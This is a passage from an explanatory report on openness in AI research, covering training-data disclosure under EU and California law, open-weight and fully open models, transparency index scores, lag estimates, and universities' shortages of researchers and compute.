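| Dolma (2023) | Allen Institute for AI | 3 trillion tokens | Open Data Commons Attribution, since 2024 |
| FineWeb (2024) | Hugging Face | 15 trillion tokens | Open Data Commons Attribution |
| Common Pile v0.1 (2025) | EleutherAI and partners | 8 terabytes | Public-domain or openly licensed text only |

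The first two licences let anyone use the collection as long as they credit its makers, but they cover only the collection, not the pages in it. The people who wrote the pages keep their copyright, so students and companies face the same uncertainty about whether training on the pages is legal.

Common Pile avoided this by taking text only from 30 sources with suitable licences or expired copyright, such as government documents, old books and open-access papers. Two models trained on it, with 7 billion weights each, performed about as well as the Llama and Llama 2 models of the same size. This is good evidence that a useful model does not require unlicensed text, but those Llama models date from 2023, and nobody has shown that the approach works at the scale of a frontier model.

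Public researchers now have plenty of ordinary web text, since FineWeb alone is larger than the training set of Llama 2. They still lack the licensed archives, the conversations of millions of users and the work of hired experts that companies use. No public corpus replaces these, and privacy would rule out publishing many of the conversations anyway.

### The European template

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. Providers must use a template, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as a balance between the public's interest and trade secrets. They give the rough size of each type of content, list large public datasets, and describe private, crawled, user and synthetic data. For crawled data, the Commission expects them to name the top 10 percent of all domains, with a shorter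 list from small companies.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models and applies to older ones from August 2027. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for public summaries of training content in January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, which they checked first. They found four from smaller developers, including the makers of Apertus, and a similar document from Microsoft that did not claim to be a summary under the EU AI Act. They graded all five documents against 242 questions, and the Apertus summary scored highest.

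The large companies published their training-content summaries around the time enforcement began. OpenAI dated the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July, three days before the deadline, although it had released the model the previous December. By 7 August there were 39 summaries, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Blankvoort and Pandit work at the lab, which is based at Trinity College Dublin. Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later included 80 summaries and another 46 models that apparently needed one but had none.

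The table compares three of them: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Muse Spark | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
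| Public datasets named | Common Crawl | None | Common Crawl |
| Most important crawled domains | Categories, such as patent and government sites | A link to a page about Meta's crawlers | Categories, plus ".com, .org, and .net" |
| User data | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings | Facebook, Instagram and use of the model itself | Chats and coding sessions that users agree to share |
| Source of synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models | A "collection of generative AI models" | Unnamed models, some of them Anthropic's own |
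| Lab's grades for transparency and usefulness | C+ and D+ | C and D+ | C and D+ |

Outsiders did learn some things from these documents. OpenAI listed which of its models had written training text for a successor, apparently for the first time. Anthropic's summary mentions "acquired physical texts", which fits a June 2025 court order describing how the company had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. The order gives much more detail than the summary.

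The companies' answers are weakest on the sites they crawled. AI Accountability Lab found in August that no provider had named the websites it crawled, and OpenAI's later summary for GPT-6 Astra doesn't name them either. In 2019, when no law required it, OpenAI published a list of 1,000 of the websites it had crawled for GPT-2. The companies may be relying on the template's wording, "summary of the most relevant domain names crawled", which could be read as allowing categories. The Commission's explanation describes a list covering the top 10 percent of domains, which leaves much less room for that reading. Most providers that use Common Crawl also don't say which snapshots they used, so nobody can look up the pages.

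The lab counts optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who volunteer more, so a C does not prove a breach. A company that trains only on licensed images also has less to explain than one that crawls the web. Still, small open projects such as Apertus and the French developer Pleias got a B+ or better for transparency by filling in the same form. A missing summary does not always mean secrecy, either. The lab lists IBM's Granite 4.1 as missing a summary, but Stanford HAI found in 2025 that IBM was the only one of 13 companies to give enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data.

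The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### What a summary can support

Even a complete summary would not let researchers do most of the work described above. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptions of data from access to it. Access can mean being able to ask whether a particular document is in the collection, or receiving part or all of it. The European template and California's law mostly require descriptions.

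Checking for test questions and tracing memorised text require only the ability to search the training data. A company could run these searches for outsiders without publishing any data, as OpenAI did for Carlini's group. It could also compute counts over the whole collection on request, which is what Razeghi's group needed. Replicating CLIP would have required access to the full collection.

Descriptions are also hard to verify. Shen and colleagues explain that a model can learn from a document without repeating it, so questioning the model cannot show that a list of sources is complete. If a company left out a dataset, the people most likely to notice would be those who had supplied or labelled the data.

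### California's law

California's AB 2013 law has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the law's 12 topics, which include the sources or owners of datasets, the number of data points, any copyrighted or personal material, and the dates of collection. The law requires only a "high-level summary", and developers need not list individual works. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices.

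The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure as a short summary that touches on each topic, and Anthropic's as more structured. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems together, with datasets of "trillions of tokens", so readers cannot tell how the data differed between models. xAI also posted a disclosure in general terms while suing to block the law.

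xAI argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and taking its trade secrets. The state replies that it is asking for factual information about a product. In March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI. He accepted that training data could be a trade secret, but found that the company had not shown that its own was unusually sensitive, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. AI researchers supported the state on appeal, arguing that undisclosed data can hide personal information and leaked test questions, as MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports.

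When the appeals court heard the case on 18 November, a judge asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand such information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and developers must comply in the meantime. xAI's two arguments are in tension, because developers have to reveal less of their trade secrets if the law accepts vaguer disclosures.

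## Model weights, code and training methods

A company can keep its training data secret and still release the finished model. Language model releases fall into roughly three levels, and each lets outsiders do different kinds of research.

| | Paid access only | Open weights with a technical report | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Claude, GPT, Gemini | DeepSeek, Kimi | OLMo, Marin, Apertus |
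| Outsiders can | Send in text and study the replies | Keep a copy, look inside it and train it further | Repeat the training, or change one part of it and see what happens |
| Outsiders cannot | Keep a copy or see the calculations | Check the training data or repeat the training | Usually afford to do this at the size of a frontier model |

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, placed Nvidia's Nemotron models between open-weight and fully open because Nvidia releases much but not all of their training data.

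### What each level allows

Companies run paid models on their own servers and can change or retire them at any time. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a model that wrote code. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used it. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access.

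Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders cannot repeat studies of it. If one group reports that a model solved 40 percent of a set of problems and a later group gets 55 percent with its successor, the later group cannot tell whether the first made a mistake or the models differ. If the first group published the model's answers, others can grade them again, but they cannot reword the questions to see whether the result holds up.

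A model can also change while keeping its name. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.0 and the June version 121.8. The margins of error overlap, so the two may have been equally capable, but readers can't tell which version a study used if it only names "GPT-4".

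Controlling access also lets a company cut off people who misuse a paid model, whereas it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to develop attacks on the Firefox browser. The model turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet sent to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

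For science, the main advantage of downloaded weights is that they stay the same. A researcher can run the same model in ten years, record its internal calculations, or train it further and compare the two versions. A good technical report adds the facts needed to estimate how much computing the developer used:

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Multiplying the number of weights a model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by 6, gives an estimate of the operations needed to train it. The 6 comes from about two operations per weight to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. For a paid model, outsiders usually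 don't know how many weights it uses per token or how many tokens it was trained on.

Fully open models also let researchers test what caused a behaviour. EleutherAI's Pythia, released in 2023, is a set of 16 models with 154 saved checkpoints each. The developers resumed training from late checkpoints after replacing masculine pronouns in the remaining data with feminine ones. The retrained models showed less gender bias on a standard test. Researchers could have measured the bias with the weights alone, but this experiment also required the training data and checkpoints.

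### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have graded AI companies on how much they disclose about their flagship foundation models, large models that people adapt to many uses. The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and give a company a point for each question that its disclosures answer adequately. About a third of the questions cover the resources used to build the model, a third the model itself, and a third its distribution and use. The results are in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

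| Edition | Companies or projects | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode, 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

The scoring method changed each time, so the rise and later fall in the averages may not mean that companies opened up and then became secretive again. In 2023 the researchers collected public information themselves and let companies contest the scores. In 2024 they asked companies to file reports, in which companies disclosed information they had never published. These disclosures were worth an average of 16.6 points per company and accounted for much of that year's rise.

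For 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the questions and made several of them harder to pass, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One new question is whether a company measures and discloses the overlap between its training data and the tests it reports. No company passed this question. A 2025 score of 41 could therefore reflect more disclosure than the same score in 2023.

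The list of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI appeared for the first time in 2025 and averaged about 22 points. The other nine averaged about 49, down about six points from 2024, while the overall average fell by 17. Harder questions may explain some of the six-point fall. Some individual scores changed much more. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained points.

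The effort a company puts into reporting also affects its score. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that wrote their own reports and six for which the researchers had to compile one. The first group averaged about 54 points and the second about 25. Companies that write reports may be more willing to disclose information, but those that don't also risk losing points for facts the researchers miss.

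Some of the evidence that companies are disclosing less doesn't depend on the scoring. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed its model's computing use, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Google published the documentation for Gemini 2.5 late, and British lawmakers complained that this broke a public commitment, according to Stanford HAI.

Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the effects on society. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about energy, carbon or water. The five large American companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Kevin Klyman, a lead author of the index, joined Google, one of the five, in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores.

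The index measures more than open science. A company also earns points for publishing its terms of use, its largest government contracts and its whistleblower protections, which would not help anyone repeat an experiment. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 points although they had released the weights of the models the researchers graded. Other researchers probably learned more from DeepSeek's model, R1, than from any other model on the list.

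### What DeepSeek published

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It didn't publish the method, and it hid the full reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1 with a report describing a way to get similar results.

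DeepSeek's method, which it had first published in a 2024 paper on mathematics, is called group relative policy optimization. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program checks each one, for example by comparing the final number with the correct one. If answer *i* earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how much the model can change in one step. Suppose the model writes 16 answers and four are correct, earning 1 point each, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If 15 of the 16 were correct, each correct answer would get only about 0.3, because the model has little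 left to learn from that question. Earlier methods usually required training a second large model to judge how well the first was doing, and DeepSeek avoided that extra computation.

DeepSeek tested the method on a model that had seen no human examples of reasoning. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from about 16 to 71 percent during training. DeepSeek also described two approaches that had not worked, which companies seldom do. A small group at Berkeley soon reproduced the basic effect in a number game for less than $30.

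DeepSeek's first report on R1 did not include the training questions or the code. *Nature* published a longer version in September 2025, to which DeepSeek had added, in response to peer review, more information about its data and the cost of the reinforcement learning stage. That stage cost about $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million DeepSeek had spent on computing for V3.

Other laboratories adopted R1's training method because DeepSeek had described it in a paper. The weights alone would not have revealed how the training worked, so the paper contributed as much to R1's scientific value as the weights did. When a company releases weights with a report that gives little detail, the model is still useful, but people learn much less from the release.

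### Kimi and Qwen

Moonshot, another Chinese company, began offering its Kimi K3.1 Pro model as a service on 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November. Researchers with enough hardware can test it, as they can R1. In the same month Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights.

Alibaba's decision largely continues its earlier practice. For more than a year, the company has released the weights of good models and sold access to its largest. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as a paid model, although Alibaba had released the weights of a smaller Qwen3 model that July. Researchers who study the downloadable models therefore can't assume that their results apply to the best one.

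A company that releases a model's weights may still not share the rest. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Open-weight models are good substitutes for open science when researchers want to study what a model does or build on it, but poor ones when they want to explain why it behaves that way. Companies can also stop releasing weights, as Meta did in April 2026 when it withheld those of Muse Spark.

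### Fully open projects

Three projects outside the large AI companies release nearly everything, though two of them rely on technology companies for money or machines.

| | OLMo | Marin | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle | Researchers led from Stanford, with the nonprofit Open Athena | Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre |
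| Main support | The institute's endowment from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen; a $152 million commitment from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia | Free use of Google's chips | Swiss public money and a public supercomputer |
| Released | Weights, checkpoints, data, code, logs | The same, plus a public record of experiments as they happen | Weights, checkpoints, code, and scripts that rebuild the data |
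| Largest model in 2025 | 32 billion weights | 32 billion weights | 70 billion weights |

Marin shows the most about how the work is done. Its researchers publicly post each planned experiment before running it, and anyone can follow the results, including the bad ones. While training their 32-billion-weight model, they saw sudden jumps in the error, tried several repairs that failed, and then changed part of the network's design partway through the run. They published a full account of these problems and repairs. Company reports usually describe only the final method, so students learn little from them about how often training goes wrong.

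These models perform well for their size. Marin's 8-billion-weight model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size on 14 of 19 standard tests, before either was trained as a chatbot. Apertus, which covers more than a thousand languages, did about as well as open-weight models of similar size on multilingual tests. Olmo 3, from November 2025, came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 of the same size on reasoning. The developers ran most of these comparisons themselves, but anyone can rerun them.

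Fully open models are much further from the frontier than open-weight models. According to the Allen Institute for AI, its OLMo 2 32B, released in March 2025, was the first fully open model to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on a set of standard tests, two years after OpenAI released that model. Using different tests, SemiAnalysis found that open-weight models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 16 months after its release. Fully open projects give outsiders the best material for studying how training works, but they cannot show whether the findings hold for models trained at much greater expense.

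### How far open-weight models trail

If secrecy keeps methods from spreading, other developers should take a long time to match the companies that withhold them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured that time with an index of test scores from the firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he looked back to the first day on which any paid model available to the public had reached the same score:

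lag = today − first day a paid model reached that score

On 3 December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. This lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

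Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, but that was in mid-October, before Kimi's weights were available. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier estimated the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months after testing a model from June, down from six to ten months for earlier models.

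Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and estimates a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Some developers probably tune their models to the public tests. Raschka put Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024, counting from the release of GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis, using its own mix of tests, found that no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek-V3 that December.

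### Does secrecy explain the lag?

The lag of open models behind closed ones shrank while the leading companies were disclosing less, so secrecy cannot be its main cause. OpenAI described GPT-3 in some detail in May 2020, but Meta did not share the weights of a model the same size until May 2022. Other developers knew roughly how to build such a model, but few had the machines and staff.

OpenAI's o1 is a clearer case because the company withheld both the method and the model's full reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 came out only 130 days after o1-preview, which is also how far behind it was at release by Raschka's measure, and DeepSeek published its method. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, and OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning worked at scale was a valuable hint.

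Computing power can also explain why open-weight models trail. A developer with fewer chips has to wait until better methods make the same performance possible with less computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many, to train the open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Kimi scored 148 on Epoch's index against GPT-5's 150. Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, so the ratio could be well off.

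Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects companies that sell access to their models to benefit increasingly from user feedback. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he suggests that these companies can train on it continuously, while developers who only release weights don't receive it. He has also argued in the newsletter that the best paid models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so the standard that open models are trying to match keeps rising.

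Some of the cybersecurity gap between open-weight and closed models may be deliberate. A company cannot recall weights it has released, so it has a good reason to keep material on cyberattacks out of the training data. Any resulting lag would not come from Anthropic's or OpenAI's secrecy.

A short lag is also weak evidence that methods spread. Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, which passes on some of its skill without revealing how the original developer produced it. Staff who change jobs bring methods with them, but mostly from one company to another. In both cases the public may get weights of nearly the same quality within months without learning what made the model good. The lag is therefore better evidence of competition between companies than of open science, and secrecy could be delaying university researchers much more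 than it delays Moonshot.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Companies sometimes release more than before. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures for the company's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss is

L = −(1/N) × sum of ln p

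where *p* is the probability the model gave to each of the N tokens that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. A lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki proposed that labs use this number to set limits on their models until they can monitor them better.

Outsiders used the figures within two days. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), with a colleague at METR, calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

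On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered with his own company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, admitted that "labs rarely share this kind of data". In his figures, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Better prediction therefore can't explain the higher scores, which Kaplan attributes to reinforcement learning.

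Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, in many cases far fewer. Outsiders had often guessed higher. Epoch AI's table gives no estimate for Claude Opus 4 or later Opus versions. Before this, such facts tended to come out informally. In 2025, for example, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025).

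Kaplan did not name the models or give exact amounts, the details that matter most to other scientists. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Anthropic attributes the savings to better algorithms but does not explain them. Competitors therefore learn that such savings are possible, but the statement gives academics little they can use in an experiment.

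Anthropic had policy reasons for disclosing these compute figures. California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models face the strictest safety rules, and Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold ten times lower, which its own figures support. In October the company had listed compute among the things its evaluators must keep private, so it evidently relaxes its secrecy when publishing helps its argument. The figures may still be correct, and other companies could be more open for the same reason.

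Raschka's lag counts only public models, while Anthropic's figures also include private ones. An unreleased Anthropic model from August scored 175.8 on the company's index, slightly above the 174.6 of Fable 5.1, the model that Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched. Counting private models might therefore add only weeks to Kimi's lag, if Anthropic's chart includes all its strong ones. The private lead is larger among the strongest models. An unreleased model from September scored 181.8, above the 179.4 of Fable 5.2, which was still the best public model in December.

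Outsiders cannot check the loss figures. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own private codebase and Anthropic used a different dataset, so the two companies' figures cannot be compared, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can calculate its loss on any text.

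## Whether universities can keep enough researchers for public science

Outsiders can check and build on what companies disclose only if enough skilled people work outside the companies, and most of those people are at universities. American universities had about 12,000 AI researchers around 2020, three times as many as in the early 2000s, so pessimists usually focus on the loss of the researchers universities most need. Researchers under 40 leave at about six times the rate of older ones. Schneier on Security quotes a larger figure from Jurowetzki and colleagues' 2025 work, in which a highly cited researcher five years into a career was 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than a ten-year veteran with average citations. That ratio compares two extremes, but it fits the same pattern.

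Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, says professors who take leave to work at companies should learn things there that they could not learn on campus and bring them back to their students. He doubts this cycle will last, because he expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay with the companies. 张 reports that he considers the consequences far more serious than most people realise. Some experience does return, since about three in ten of those who left, former students included, were no longer in industry five years later.

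### What students lose when a professor leaves

Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, tried to measure how the departure of AI professors affected the students left behind. Their sample was 504 people who graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018 and then founded AI start-ups. They scored each university on how heavily it had lost AI professors, and counted departures four to six years before a student graduated separately from those one to three years before.

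When a university's loss of tenured professors was one standard deviation higher, nearly 5 percent fewer of the students who graduated four to six years later became AI founders. Those who did raised 20 percent ($1.66 million) less early funding. More recent departures had no significant effect, and neither did those of untenured staff. The timing makes sense if teaching matters, because a student who graduated in 2016 probably never met a professor who left in 2011 but may well have taken courses from one who left in 2014. The effect was also stronger for master's and doctoral students, for professors of deep learning, and at universities with a top-ten computer science department.

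Gofman and Jin checked several other explanations.

| Other explanation | What they found |
|---|---|
| The best students went elsewhere | No sign that universities losing professors attracted fewer winners of prestigious AI fellowships |
| Students lost the professors' contacts with local investors | Start-ups in the university's own city did not suffer more |
| The local economy was weak | 87 percent of founders set up in another city, and the effect on them was larger |
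| The whole university was declining | No effect on other information technology start-ups |
| Professors hired the would-be founders | No effect from recent departures, whose students the professors knew best |

The last check is the least convincing, since a professor may need a few years in a company before hiring anyone. Only one of the two time windows gave a significant result, so the finding may be partly luck. Founding a company is also an odd measure of what a student contributes to public science. The study supports the claim that students learn less about AI after a good teacher leaves, but it doesn't show that they publish less.

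Nithya Ruff, who chairs the Linux Foundation's board, goes further, writing that a departing professor would have trained the next ten researchers, so the damage compounds with each cohort. Gofman and Jin's 5 percent is much milder, probably because universities hire replacements. Ruff also mentions that Uber recruited about 40 people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics programme in 2015. A whole team is harder to replace than one professor, though Uber gave the university $5.5 million for robotics later that year.

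### The computing gap

Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). Most could use between one and eight graphics chips at a time. About a tenth had access to Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for training large models, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. The sample is small, but even rich universities were short of chips in 2024, when Stanford's language processing group, one of the best known in the world, had fewer than 70.

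In an earlier survey, however, Micah Musser and colleagues at Georgetown University asked more than 400 AI researchers in companies and universities how they would spend extra money. About half would first have hired people, and only about a fifth would first have bought computing. The survey took place in 2022, before the boom in large language models, and researchers who have never had a thousand chips may not plan experiments that need them.

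A rough calculation shows what a typical group can afford. In training, an H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. At a rent of $2 an hour,

cost = $2 × operations ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸)

| Training run | Operations | Time on eight H100s | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 6.5 days | $2,500 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion weights | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 11 years | $1.6 million |
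| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33 years | $4.6 million |
| GPT-5 (Epoch AI's speculative estimate) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 650 years | $92 million |

These figures are somewhat optimistic. DeepSeek put its own costs at a little under $6 million, and Khandelwal's group estimated that the small Pythia model would take 18 days to train on four chips, or nine days on eight chips.

Renting eight H100s for a year would cost about $140,000. The main award that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gives young professors starts at $400,000 over five years, so the rent would use it up before the end of the third year, leaving nothing for students. The table also covers only one successful run per model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training of the models it released.

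A university group can train models of about a billion weights, and a well-funded consortium can train one of 32 billion, but no university can train a model like GPT-5.

### Who builds the models

Of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI recorded for 2025, Stanford HAI attributes 87 to companies, five to companies and universities together, and one to a university. In the early 2010s, academic labs built about 65 percent of large machine learning models on their own, according to 爱范儿. Only four of the 95 models from 2025 came with open-source training code.

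Epoch AI chooses models for its list partly for record performance, so the list mostly shows who can pay for big training runs. Universities produce plenty of proofs, new training methods and careful tests of other people's models, but the list can't include them.

Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, argues that as leading researchers join companies with closed models, the West becomes less able to compete with Chinese open models. 张 gives the example of Stanford's Sanmi Koyejo, who, before joining Meta, supervised the doctoral student who developed the 32-billion-weight Marin model. Another departing professor, Rahul Jain, had been working on reinforcement learning for small open models.

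Her argument is weak for open-weight models, because companies build nearly all of them. It is stronger for fully open models, because so few groups build them that losing one supervisor could matter.

### Work that needs fewer chips

Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities cannot compete with company labs at the frontier and should concentrate on work that companies will not do for them: judging the quality of research, tracking where knowledge comes from and whether others can reproduce it, and acting as a counterweight to private interests. Both hold senior posts at the National University of Singapore, so they are advising institutions like their own.

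Their argument has a difficulty, which they partly acknowledge when they write that universities struggle to examine or reproduce proprietary models. Researchers cannot judge a model they cannot examine. Testing can also be expensive. In 2025 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine tests of AI agents. A good group can afford that, but it would take half a year's money from a young professor's grant. Safety research can cost much more. 爱范儿 reports that Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined Google DeepMind because she needed its data, computing and budget for safety research.

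Universities can develop new methods cheaply. One example is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published in 2022. It computes the same comparisons between words as an ordinary transformer but moves less data between slow and fast memory. PyTorch now includes it.

A year later Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, also at Stanford, published direct preference optimization, a way to train a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers had previously trained a separate model to predict those choices, and then used reinforcement learning to please it. The Stanford group trained on the choices directly, by minimising

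loss = −ln σ(β[ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here *w* is the answer a person preferred and *l* the one they rejected. π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability at the start of this training. β is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At the start π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the model makes preferred answers more likely, and rejected ones less likely, than before this training. With β at 0.1, a bracket of 10 gives a loss of 0.31.

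"Direct Preference Optimization", a 2023 paper from Stanford, introduced a method for training language models on human preferences and tested it on models with up to 6 billion weights. Meta later used the method to train Llama 3, so a small university group can still change what the biggest companies do. But the largest model in the paper was GPT-J, whose weights EleutherAI had released, and without open weights the group would have needed to train something similar first. Successes like this also don't show which ideas other groups dropped for lack of chips.

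Stanford HAI's directors say that universities are short of software engineers as well as computing. AI may ease the shortage of engineers. According to The Information, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton told a conference that AI will increasingly run the experiments, while researchers supply the hypotheses. He also said that AI lacks the creativity for major breakthroughs in AI research, but that is harder to maintain after a year in which AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures. Even if he is right that AI will run more of the experiments, companies may gain more from this than universities. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day its median researcher works. OpenAI's researchers also use models months ahead of any that a professor can buy.

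Frazier wrote the essay with Bharat Chandar. They work at the University of Texas and Stanford, and have watched friends and colleagues leave both universities. They stayed because they fear that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. An academic at New York University gave Fortune a similar reason for putting his university work ahead of many industry offers, saying that responsible AI depends on good teaching. These three cases don't show how many researchers turn companies down. But the news rarely covers those who do, so reports of professors leaving give a one-sided picture.

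### Public computing

The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, summarizing a study by Akcigit and colleagues, suggests that public computing and access to data may now matter as much to innovation as ordinary research subsidies. In January 2023 a US federal task force proposed such a programme, the National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers access to computers, data and software and cost $2.6 billion over six years.

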